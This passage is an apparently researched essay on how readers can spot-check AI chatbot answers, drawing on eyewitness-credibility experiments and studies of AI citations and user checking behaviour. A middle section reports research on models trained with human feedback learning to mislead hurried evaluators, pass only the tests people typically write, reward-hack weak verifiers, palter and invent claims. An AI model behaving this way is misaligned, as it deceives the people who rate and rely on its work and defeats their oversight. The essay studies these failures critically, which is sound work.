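Alam left open whether the maxim had survived, and Bress answered that it had. Daniel Ani, a Nigerian separatist, had signed a statement admitting that he paid a woman to marry him for immigration purposes. He later said that an official had forced him to sign, but the immigration judge didn't believe him. The judge found his testimony about persecution largely believable and consistent, but rejected it because of the marriage. The judge accepted that he had escaped from the police in 2004, which a newspaper confirmed, but did not treat the article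 as support for his account of detention and abuse in 2002.

Bress upheld the decision. He wrote that careless errors about side issues don't support an inference of lying, but deliberately deceiving immigration officials can support one on its own. A court may still overturn a finding based on such deception, but Ani could cite no case in which the Ninth Circuit had overturned one. When fraud is proven, then, a judge's permission to disbelieve the rest of the testimony works almost like the old duty to disbelieve it. The ruling doesn't establish that Ani's story was false, because the appeals court asked only whether the evidence compelled a different finding, and courts rarely learn whether a story they disbelieved was true.

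### Which reasons apply to a chatbot

Some reasons for the maxim have nothing to do with evidence. Story and the court in *The Betsy* appealed to morality, and the Ninth Circuit has stressed that the immigration system depends on applicants telling the truth. Disbelieving a liar punishes the lie and may deter others. Throwing away an AI answer does neither, so these reasons don't justify discarding parts that are still useful.

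The inference from one lie to others requires intent, and a wrong date from a chatbot is usually no evidence of intent, since the model may have guessed. Story's test for deliberate falsehood also works badly here because a model, unlike a sailor asked where he was born, can be wrong about facts that any person would know. A citation to a page that the system never opened is closer to his examples, since the system could have kept a record of what it opened, but even that may be a process fault rather than deceit.

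Posner's witness with the "completely unreliable" memory is a better comparison for a chatbot. In the example with honest and dishonest witnesses, a lapse of memory left the estimate of honesty at 70%, but it would have lowered an estimate of how well the witness remembers, which is the estimate a chatbot's reader needs. An invented reference shows that the model filled at least one gap with a guess, and other claims, such as the one about the radiator, may be guesses too. This inference doesn't assume any intent to deceive, but it is much weaker than the maxim. With the clustering estimated earlier, another claim is still about 83% likely to be right after one confirmed error.

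A witness's false claim casts doubt on their other claims partly because the same person made them all. That reason is weaker for a chatbot, because one answer can combine sentences recalled from training with others copied from a web page. Witnesses also have motives to lie about what matters, whereas a model's errors depend more on how well its training covered a subject, so a model's error on an important point is not in itself a worse sign than one on a trivial point.

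Corroboration also works for chatbots. If an independent source confirms a figure, the figure stands however many of the reply's references are invented. The source should also have no reason to favour the claim. Story could rely on the captain's admissions because they hurt the captain's own case. Likewise, an owner checking the lifespan of a new boiler would do better to rely on a boiler manufacturer that concedes fifteen years than on the heat pump makers' guide.

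## Experiments on whether details reveal a witness's accuracy

The maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" implies that a witness's errors on one matter predict errors on others. Courts can seldom test this, but psychologists can, by showing people a filmed or staged crime and comparing their accounts with the facts. These experiments resemble a spot check because they measure whether details an outsider can verify predict the accuracy of a statement the outsider can't verify.

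### Consistency between accounts

In *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy*, Brewer, Potter and colleagues (1999) asked potential jurors which behaviours on the witness stand suggest that testimony is inaccurate. Contradicting an earlier statement ranked highest. To test this belief, the researchers showed witnesses a film of a robbery and interviewed them twice, two weeks apart.

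It was only slightly right. The researchers measured consistency in several ways, including the number of direct contradictions and how far the two interviews agreed on details. No single measure explained more than 10% of the variance in witnesses' overall accuracy, a correlation of about 0.32. Contradictions and overall agreement together predicted accuracy better than either did alone. But a witness's accuracy on one aspect of the testimony did not predict accuracy on the others.

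Two experiments at the University of Illinois, published in 2016, seem to contradict this. In one, 77 students looked at 60 simple drawings for five seconds each, then typed the names of as many as they could remember. After playing a computer game for a few minutes, they tried again. Students who gave more items on only one of the two tests tended to be less accurate on the items they gave on both. The correlation was −0.76, so inconsistency explained 58% of the variance in accuracy. In the other experiment, about 150 students studied 40 objects on a table, and the correlation was −0.46.

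A few people produced most of the effect, however. When the researchers left out the four most extreme students in the first experiment, the correlation dropped to −0.30, or 9% of the variance. When they left out twelve in the second, it dropped to −0.23, or 5%. These figures fall within the 10% limit that Brewer and colleagues found, so the two sets of results disagree less than they seem to. Very inconsistent people may well deserve distrust, but ordinary differences in consistency are a weak guide to accuracy.

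The Illinois researchers suggest that a person's errors could be linked because people differ in how sure they have to be before they report a memory. Someone who writes down faint memories will get more of them wrong, and will also be less consistent, because faint memories come and go. This affects every item on the list in the same way. The aspects of a robbery are less alike, which may be why accuracy on one didn't predict accuracy on another in the film experiment.

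Some inconsistency between interviews is normal. Gilbert and Fisher (2006) showed people short films of crimes and interviewed them twice. On average, participants gave 20.4 details in both interviews, 9.2 only in the first and 8.4 only in the second, so nearly half of the details appeared in only one interview. Most of those details were still correct. Liars may be unusually consistent. Fisher, Vrij and Leins (2013) point out in *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* that a good liar can repeat the earlier story to sound truthful.

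### Remembering the surroundings and missing the face

Remembering more details can even be a sign that a witness identified the wrong person. Wells and Leippe (1981) compared how many of 11 peripheral details witnesses remembered with whether they later identified the culprit. On average, witnesses who picked the wrong person remembered 8.50 details, those who picked the culprit remembered 6.36, and those who picked nobody remembered 5.11.

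Cutler, Penrod and Martens (1987), in *The Reliability of Eyewitness Identification*, tried to replicate this with 165 students. Each student watched one of 64 versions of a four-minute video in which a woman talks to several people and is then robbed. The students answered questions about the scene, and either within half an hour or a week later they viewed a video lineup of eight people. For 93 of them the lineup did not include the robber, so the correct response was to pick nobody. Only 61 of the 165 students (37%) responded correctly.

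The peripheral questions were about the colour of the victim's sweater, which hand the robber held his weapon in, and how many people the victim had spoken to beforehand. Students who answered more of these correctly tended to do worse at the lineup, with a correlation of −0.21.

This relationship is weak, with a correlation of −0.21. If a lawyer divided the witnesses into two equal groups by how well they remembered the peripheral details, about 27% of the better group and 47% of the worse group would have responded correctly at the lineup. Being in the better group therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.63 for a correct response, so a good memory for peripheral details should slightly lower the lawyer's trust in a witness's identification.

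Cutler and colleagues tentatively suggest that a witness has limited attention and only a few seconds to use it, so looking at the surroundings leaves less attention for the face. A witness who can't study the face, because of a disguise for example, may study everything else instead. Some of their results fit this explanation. Students who saw the robber in a hat that covered his hair did worse at the lineup (27% correct, compared with 45%) and remembered slightly more peripheral details, though the difference in details could be due to chance. Identifications were far less accurate for the robbery on a lakeside path than for the one in a liquor store (17% against 55%), but memory for the surroundings was better.

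Other results fit less well. The researchers told some students to pay attention to faces and others to pay attention to objects. The first group responded correctly at the lineup 44% of the time, compared with 28% for the second. If attention to faces came at the expense of the surroundings, the first group should also have remembered fewer peripheral details, but the instruction had no significant effect on memory for those details.

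Another possible explanation is that remembering a lot makes people more willing to pick somebody. Students with better memory for the surroundings chose a person from the lineup more often (a correlation of 0.22), and students who chose somebody were less often right (−0.50), because more than half of the lineups contained no robber. Adjusting for this reduces the correlation of −0.21 to about −0.12, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero in a sample of this size. But Cutler and colleagues report that the relationship was similar in the lineups that included the robber, where choosing somebody was not associated with being wrong. Both explanations are probably partly correct.

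Descriptions of the robber himself were no better as a test. In *Neil v. Biggers* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court listed the accuracy of a witness's earlier description among the factors to consider when judging an identification. In this experiment, errors in estimating the robber's height and weight had a correlation of only −0.04 with correct identification. Estimating a man's height and recognising his face seem to take different abilities, so even a detail about the right subject can be uninformative.

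### What jurors infer from details

Jurors tend to draw the opposite conclusion from the one these results support. Wells and Leippe also played testimony to mock jurors, who gave less credit to an identification if the witness had got peripheral details wrong.

Jurors are generally not very good at judging witnesses' accuracy. Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor (1989), in *Mock-Juror Belief of Accurate and Inaccurate Eyewitnesses*, had lawyers question 16 witnesses to a staged crime in a real courthouse. The 178 students who watched the recordings believed 69% of the testimony, and believed accurate and inaccurate witnesses at about the same rate.

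Details can influence jurors even when nobody checks them. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) gave participants written accounts of a car accident involving a pedestrian and of a robbery and murder. In both cases, witnesses for the two sides contradicted each other, and the researchers varied how much detail the witnesses gave. The amount of detail affected whom the participants believed, how they divided the blame for the accident and whether they thought the accused was guilty. Some participants reasoned that a witness who gives more details must remember the offender better, an inference that failed in the lineup experiments.

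Bell and Loftus followed this in 1989 with a paper on the persuasive power of a few minor details. The effect may not be very general. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* reports that Bell and Jones (1994) ran four studies and found that minor details did not significantly affect how honest a witness seemed.

Contradictions have clearer effects. In *Effects of Inconsistent Eyewitness Statements on Mock-Jurors' Evaluations of the Eyewitness*, Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995) made four versions of a video in which lawyers question a bank teller about a robbery. In some versions, the teller admitted that she had earlier given different answers about the robber's appearance, such as whether he was clean-shaven. In others, her answers had differed on peripheral details, such as the model of his car and whether a security guard was present. Twenty-five people watched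 each version.

| What the teller contradicted | Viewers who voted guilty | Her credibility, from 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 3.12 |
| Four peripheral details | 20% | 1.88 |
| Four details of the robber's appearance | 12% | 1.96 |
| All eight | 8% | 0.88 |

Contradictions about the surroundings damaged the teller's credibility as much as contradictions about the robber, but only contradictions about the robber's appearance reduced convictions by a statistically significant amount. The groups were small, though, and 20% of 25 people is five votes. The viewers also saw little other evidence, so they may have given the contradictions more weight than jurors in a full trial would.

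In *Effects of Inconsistencies in Eyewitness Testimony on Mock-Juror Decision Making*, Berman and Cutler (1996) found that mock jurors penalised a witness for adding new information on the stand, but penalised contradictions more. This is broadly sensible, because a contradiction means that at least one of the statements is wrong, while a late addition means only that the witness left something out earlier. In the Illinois experiments, items that people first remembered on the later test were about as accurate as items they had remembered earlier and then forgotten.

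Lavis and Brewer (2017), in *Effects of a Proven Error on Evaluations of Witness Testimony*, found in two experiments that one proven error made people doubt the rest of the testimony, because they came to see the witness as dishonest or forgetful. They also found some evidence that an error about a less important detail spread more doubt than one about an important detail. Courts that require a falsehood to be material, by contrast, try to give more weight to errors about important details.

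### A confident witness who makes a mistake

How much an error should count also depends on how sure the witness was. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on this (described in Jarrett, 2007, *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*). In the first, 48 students read a court transcript about a campus theft. The main witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted some uncertainty, and in half of the transcripts the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when the thief had left.

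The confident witness was more credible than the uncertain one without the error, but less credible with it. An uncertain witness who had made an error was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a confident one who had made none.

In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident by a confident and an uncertain witness, and at first they believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about an unrelated detail, what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible.

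The researchers conclude that people judge a source's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found the same pattern in later experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident. The reasoning is sound, because an error made with certainty weakens every other statement the witness made with the same certainty. The listener already knew that a witness who said "I think it was about nine" might be wrong, so that error reveals nothing new. But using a mistake about that morning's errands to judge testimony about the accident still assumes that the witness's confidence is equally reliable on both subjects.

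### Checkable details and liars

All of these studies concern honest people who make mistakes. The verifiability approach is a method of detecting lies that counts the details in a speaker's account that an investigator *could* check, such as a phone call or a meeting with a named person. It assumes that liars want to give plenty of details to sound credible, but that a false detail may expose them if somebody can check it. Liars should therefore prefer details that nobody can check.

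In *The verifiability approach* (2014), Nahari, Vrij and Fisher found that the method worked better when people knew beforehand that the verifiability of their statements would be checked. They collected written statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not, and warned half of them about the check. Truthful people can respond to the warning by adding details that an investigator can check. Liars can try to adapt too, but they have few true details to add and take a risk with every false one.

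Later studies found smaller effects. The effect size in the table is the average number of checkable details truth tellers gave minus the average number liars gave, divided by the typical spread within a group. The last column converts the effect size into the chance that a randomly chosen truth teller gave more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar, assuming that both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If the groups did not differ, this chance would be 50%.

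| Evidence | Effect size | Truth teller gave more |
|---|---|---|
| Nahari and colleagues, people who received the warning | 1.14 | 79% |
| Replication with 72 people, all warned | 0.50 | 64% |
| Combined analysis of 28 results | 0.49 | 64% |
| Combined analysis of 20 results | 0.42 | 62% |

Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) ran the replication, reported in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*. Their liars had stolen an exam and claimed to have been doing ordinary things on campus. The researchers had published their plan in advance, so they could not choose the most favourable analysis afterwards. But the study had only 72 people, so the true effect could be anywhere from nearly zero to nearly one.

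*Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach*, an analysis of 28 results, found that the difference in checkable details between truth tellers and liars was larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi and smaller when speakers had an incentive to appear credible. This is a problem for practical use, since real suspects always have that incentive. *The Verifiability Approach* (Palena and Caso, 2021), which covered 20 results from 1,532 people, found that the difference depended on whether the researchers had told speakers about the test. The number of uncheckable details did not separate liars from truth tellers.

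An effect size of 0.49 doesn't help much in judging a single statement. If an investigator believed every speaker who gave more checkable details than the midpoint between the averages for truthful and lying speakers, passing that cutoff would carry a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. That would raise a 50% chance that the speaker was truthful to only 60%.

CREST, a British research centre on security threats, also warns interviewers that some details can be checked without confirming a suspect's story. If a suspect says that a certain person was at an event, the interviewer has to establish that the person was there, not just that the person exists.

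### Which findings carry over to AI answers

Counting checkable details is the least useful of these tests for someone reading a chatbot's answer. The test depends on the speaker's fear that somebody will check, and a chatbot's invented references are full of checkable details. Checking whether the details are right can help, though CREST's warning applies there too.

The negative effect of peripheral details probably doesn't carry over to chatbots either. A witness who studies a sweater has less time to study the face, but copying a grant figure correctly doesn't make a model understand radiators any less. A similar trade-off could arise if a system can run only a few searches and uses them on whatever is easiest to find. But the measurements on chatbots show a weak positive link between accuracy on different facts about the same topic, so a correct grant figure is more likely to be uninformative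 than a bad sign.

The explanation of the Illinois results applies better to AI answers. A person who writes down faint memories resembles a model that guesses instead of answering "I don't know". One invented detail should therefore lower trust in the other claims the model writes from memory, even on different subjects.

Similarly, if every statement in an answer sounds equally certain, one wrong statement shows that the tone doesn't distinguish reliable statements from guesses. If the answer had marked the wrong statement as doubtful, the reader would have less reason to doubt the others.

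Across these experiments, the accuracy of a detail predicts the accuracy of an important claim only if the same process produced both. People memorised the drawings on a list together, so errors on some drawings weakly predicted errors on others. The colour of a sweater and the identity of a robber came from separate acts of looking. In the heat pump reply, the two facts about the grant are like two drawings from one list, while the grant and the radiators are more like the sweater and the robber.

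A reader can use this to choose a better check. Suppose the important claim is that the heat pumps in the trial delivered three units of heat per unit of electricity, and the owner can't judge how the researchers measured it. The owner can still check another number from the trial. The number of homes, 700, is a poor choice because it appears in the summary, so the system could have copied it without reading further. A better check is to ask the chatbot for another result from the same table as the efficiency figure, such as the average for the coldest month, and compare the reply with the paper. To get that number right, the system has to find the table and read the correct row, as it should have done for the efficiency figure.

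## When AI systems are trained or built to pass the checks

A spot check is informative only if careless answers fail it more often than careful ones. Developers can remove that difference, deliberately or not, by improving only the parts of answers that readers check. Answers then pass more often, and each pass is weaker evidence that the rest of the answer is accurate.

### Better dates, the same radiators

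In the earlier example, 70% of answers are careful. Careful answers get 98% of their claims right, and careless ones get 80%. A new version of the chatbot might improve the dates, sums and links in careless answers but still get only 80% of their other claims right.

| Accuracy of checkable claims in careless answers | Checks that pass | Probability of "careful" after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
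| 80% | 92.6% | 74% | 19% |
| 90% | 95.6% | 72% | 32% |
| 95% | 97.1% | 71% | 48% |
| 98% | 98.0% | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.98 ÷ 0.98, or 1, so the expected accuracy of the other claims stays at 92.6% no matter how many checks pass. A failure is uninformative too, because careful answers fail just as often. But the chatbot seems better, because three checks in a row now succeed 94% of the time, up from 81%. A reader who still treats three passes as good evidence will be reassured more often, even though the passes no longer provide any evidence about the other claims.

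The check would also stop working if careless answers became 98% accurate in everything, but then readers could trust the whole answer without it. A pass doesn't show whether accuracy improved throughout the answer or only in the claims that are easy to check, so it matters how the improvement came about.

### Real links from search tools

Links are the clearest real example. Search tools have made most links in AI answers genuine, so a working link is much weaker evidence about the rest of an answer than it was in 2023. But the linked pages support the claims far less often than the links work, as the deep research reports showed.

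Rao and colleagues gave models a tool that checks whether a link loads, but not what is on the page. Even with the tool, GPT-5-nano, a small model, kept proposing flagged links, and 48 invented links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. A dead link can therefore still be a sign of a weak system.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested seven configurations of AI models and found that search raised accuracy on checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. But when the models all received the same search results, they answered between 2.6% and 76% of requests without opening any page, relying on the short extracts that a search engine shows. The paper found unfaithful citations in 6.4% of these cases, compared with 2.3% when the model had opened the page it cited, and a reader sees the same kind of link in both cases.

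The type of source an answer cites can also mislead readers. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange websites to ten models and had GPT-4o-mini judge 761,495 of the resulting citations. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable type of source in only 8.0% of citations but misreported its sources in 42.3%. Claude Haiku chose an unsuitable type in 30.1% and misreported its sources in only 12.3%. A reader who trusted whichever answer cited more official websites would have preferred GPT-5's, which misreported sources more often.

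The researchers conclude that a citation's failures are independent, because 0.42% of citations failed all three of their tests (suitability, accuracy and whether the source's purpose fits the question), the share expected by chance. But their other figures imply a slight trade-off between suitability and accuracy, since models misreported about 33% of the suitable sources and 24% of the unsuitable ones. Part of that gap comes from differences between models, and the researchers could not retrieve the pages behind 37% of the citations.

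### Rewards for good citations

Developers can also train a model to cite better. In reinforcement learning, people or software score a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), Huang, Hu and colleagues rewarded a small Llama 2 model for including the key facts, citing passages that support its sentences and leaving out irrelevant citations.

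They then tested the model on expert questions from a collection it had not seen in training. The share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51% to 66%, but the share of factually correct claims barely moved, from 83.5% to 83.8%. Someone checking the citations would have found the trained model much better, though its claims were about as likely to be false as before.

Huang and colleagues also tried each kind of reward separately. On open-ended questions, a model rewarded only for key facts included 13.6% of them, compared with 11.9% for a model trained with all the rewards, but a smaller share of its sentences were supported (41% compared with 61%). A model rewarded only for citations had slightly more supported sentences (63%) and included slightly fewer key facts (11.2%).

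Rewarding agreement with sources can also teach a model to rely on them too much. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949. The source correctly gives 1949 as the year of publication, but Orwell wrote the novel in 1948. A hurried reader who searches the page for "1949" may accept the claim.

### Approval from people in a hurry

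In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the chatbot to score well with the second model. If the raters do little checking, an answer can earn a high score just by looking right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, too little time to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. The other model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

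Training raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the outputs more accurate. On problems the models got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted many more of the trained models' outputs.

| Task, and what earned the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | After training | Highest possible likelihood ratio of approval, before | After |
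|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Questions, votes from a public chatbot site | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The last two columns assume that evaluators accepted every correct output, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the share of wrong outputs accepted. The evaluators also rejected some correct outputs, so their approval was weaker evidence than these ratios indicate.

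The programming task is the closest to a spot check. Evaluators in a pilot study tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest of an average of 34 tests per program. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen them. It had evidently learned what kind of test people write. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be fooled in the same way.

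### A failed replication

The question-answering results have since come under serious criticism. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages very short. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was not given the passage, so training could teach the answering model to sound right but could do little to make it more accurate. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

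Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two question-answering setups with fuller passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The fuller passages were only part of the cause. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, but they found that the experiment's code also cut about 30% of the problem descriptions short. They report that Wen's team defended the limited information as realistic because human judges work under similar limits.

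The critics accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They object that the experiment shows little about how strong the effect is in ordinary training, and that seems right. But the flawed setup resembles a situation that matters to a spot-checker, in which nobody scoring an answer knows whether the radiators are large enough, so training can reward only how convincing the claim sounds.

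Two more experiments found that training for approval or persuasion makes answers more misleading. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering. Paltering misleads people with true statements, so a reader who checks the facts one by one won't catch it.

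In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small models only for changing a listener's beliefs. After 100 training steps, the models made up more than six claims per conversation with a stubborn listener, up from about one. This is the opposite of what the table at the start of this section shows. If training ignores whether claims are true, even the easily checked ones can get worse, which makes a spot check more useful.

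### Citations that win votes

How training on approval changes an AI system's citations depends on which answers people prefer. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website that showed users two anonymous answers from models with web search and asked which they preferred. Across 12,652 votes collected between March and May 2025, answers with more citations tended to win.

A language model judged whether each cited page supported its claim in about 800 conversations. The researchers then fitted a standard statistical model of paired choices, in which a positive coefficient means that a feature is associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. An increase of one unit in either, on the model's standardised scale, corresponds to about 1.3 times the odds of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant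 effect.

These are correlations, and length may explain part of the result, because users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations. Users with no expertise in a subject may also have good reasons to prefer a well-sourced answer without opening the sources. Still, users' votes barely favored citations that support the text over those that don't.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses mathematically how training a chatbot on biased preferences affects how often it agrees with the user. If answers that agree earn higher rewards on average than answers that don't, training for reward initially makes agreement more common, even when the user is wrong. The same reasoning suggests that training on votes like those in Search Arena would produce more citations, including irrelevant ones, unless the developers also rewarded citations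 for supporting the claims.

### When the gains spread

Training a model on checkable claims can also make its uncheckable claims more accurate. A model that learns to get dates right by reading its sources carefully should report other things in them more accurately too. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on actual correctness gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. Ma, Shi and colleagues trained a reward model to judge first whether a sentence matched its sources and then whether it was true. Training with it improved the correctness of answers by up to 30.3%, though the reward model had learned from people who verified each sentence.

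Gains from training an AI system to pass a check seem to extend further beyond that check when the check is stronger. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on medical and scientific questions, with an AI verifier scoring each answer against a list of criteria. When the verifier was GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose sharply, while a reference panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. When it was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the training score and the panel's scores rose together.

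A separate medical test, HealthBench, showed the same difference. The model trained with the weak verifier reached its best score partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. Even so, the whole panel rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the strong verifier had newly marked as met.

Training on a check is most likely to improve the rest of the answer when the check is hard to pass without being right. A system can produce a working link without reading the page, but it is much harder to satisfy a judge who reads the page and knows the subject. Even checking that an answer is correct can be a weak test of the reasoning behind it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only the final answer to a science problem encourages models to guess answers and test them instead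 of deriving them.

### Checks that nobody can predict

Companies that pay people online to label pictures or transcribe receipts face a similar problem. They mix in test questions whose answers they know, and dismiss workers who get too many wrong. This works as long as the workers can't tell which questions are tests.

But it takes work to establish the right answers, so companies reuse their test questions. Suppose 10,000 pictures each need labels from three people, and a tenth of the questions each worker sees come from a set of 50 tests. An ordinary picture then appears three times, while each test appears about 67 times. Workers who compare notes will soon recognise the tests, and can then get excellent test scores by answering those carefully while guessing the rest.

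The company can avoid this by choosing what to check after the work is finished, for example by having an expert redo a random sample of the labels. Workers who can't tell which labels the expert will pick have to take equal care with all of them.

A chatbot is unlikely to be able to predict which claims a particular reader will check, but training can prepare it for the kinds of claims people usually check. Dates are one such kind, even when nobody has looked up that particular date before. In the heat pump reply, a system that took care only with the four subclaims that are easy to check would pass any check the owner made of them. If the owner instead picked two of the ten subclaims at random, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was not among those four, though the owner would probably need help to check it.

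Asking about the heat pumps' efficiency in the coldest month of the trial, as in the previous section, takes less effort. Few people ask this, so training has probably not prepared the system for it specifically. If it became a standard check, developers would have a reason to make the system get that one figure right, and a correct reply would be weaker evidence about the rest of the answer.

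## Whether readers check sources, and what they conclude

Most people who read an AI answer never open its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults who let an app track them. In March 2025 they made 68,879 Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. Most of these summaries cited at least three sources, but people clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits. They also clicked ordinary search results less often when a summary appeared (8% of visits, compared with 15% when none did). Part of that gap may come from differences in the searches, since Google shows summaries more often for longer searches and for questions.

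The 1% is a rough measure of how often people check summaries. The researchers missed some clicks because they reran the searches in April to see what the summaries contained and recorded only the first three links in each. People can also check a summary by searching again, and many searches don't need a check. But even a rate several times higher would leave nearly all summaries unchecked.

People look at sources more often when asked to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students assessed the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, with no instructions about the references. Students hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked about 12%, the highest rates of the nine. They still mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5. Twelve people are too few to rank the chatbots,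 but the low rates fit the browsing data.

Surveys give much higher figures for checking than click records do. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT. Among those who used it, 38% said they always verify its answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. But some who said they always verify also said they rely uncritically on its summaries. The paper also counts comparing an answer with one's own knowledge as verification, which click records would not show.

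### Random citations in a live experiment

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust. They recruited 303 people online, who each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. The citations were either web pages that Google returned for the finished answer or random links from other participants' questions. They appeared as numbers, and participants could see the web address by holding the mouse over one.

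The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. Valid citations added 0.39 points to the rating, and random ones added about 0.13. With roughly 1,000 ratings in each group, an increase as small as 0.13 could easily be chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

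The lower ratings for answers with random citations are hard to explain. A random citation looks like a valid one until the reader hovers over it, and participants did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). The checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so they can account for less than 0.1 point of the 0.27-point gap. The rest may reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups. It is safer to conclude that citations raised trust even though participants rarely checked them.

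Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. The share was 58% among those who saw five per answer and 25% among those who saw one, but people are also more likely to move the mouse over a citation by accident when there are five. The experiment counted a glance at a web address as a check, so the share of answers whose sources anyone read was probably lower.

### Why checking goes with distrust

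Participants tended to give lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. They rated each answer only once, after they had the chance to check, so the result doesn't show that checking made them less trusting. People who already doubt an answer have more reason to look at its source. Ding and colleagues interpret the checking as a sign of distrust, following the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting people means not monitoring them.

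An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a reader doubts half of all answers and rates them 6, and finds the other half fine and rates them 9. The reader checks 18% of the doubtful answers and 2% of the others, and never changes a rating afterwards. The checked answers would average 6.3 and the unchecked ones 7.6, although checking had no effect on trust.

Differences between people could produce the same pattern, since a sceptical person may both check more and give lower ratings. Checking probably lowered trust in some cases, such as when a participant found that a link led to an unrelated page. To measure that effect, the researchers would have to choose at random which participants see the source, instead of letting participants decide.

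### Why people check, or don't

In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, a quarter of the participants said they decide whether to verify an answer based on what could go wrong if it is false. They tended to check answers for university or professional work and to accept answers to everyday questions. One participant reported being more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed less logical.

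The effort of checking also affects whether readers do it. In Ouyang and Narechania's study, students hovered over references more often than they clicked them. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people a browser extension for checking an article about films against a table of data. It had two AI tools, as well as tools for searching the table and drawing charts. One participant avoided drawing charts because it took too much mental effort. The researchers found that people less skilled with charts had to rely on AI tools they trusted less, so a reader who skips a check may still doubt the answer.

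Knowing the topic can make readers more or less likely to check a source. Readers who know it can often spot an error without opening the source, but those who don't may have no reason to suspect one. In the survey, 14% of ChatGPT users were unsure whether they had ever encountered an invented answer. One participant didn't check because they assumed the information came from valid Google sources.

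Prior belief affects which errors people notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how people respond to an AI model's flawed reasoning. Agreement with the model's answer had the strongest influence on trust, and people who agreed and trusted more noticed fewer errors. Here too the cause could run either way, because someone who misses an error has less reason to disagree. But several survey participants said they check an answer only if it seems wrong or strange. The owner who believes that heat pumps fail in freezing weather would therefore check a chatbot answer that says otherwise and accept one that repeats the mistake.

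Checking only the claims that seem strange also gives a biased sample of an answer. If a reader's suspicions are better than chance, the claims they check will be wrong more often than the rest, which makes the answer look worse than it is. Checking only the claims that are easy to verify makes it look better than it is.

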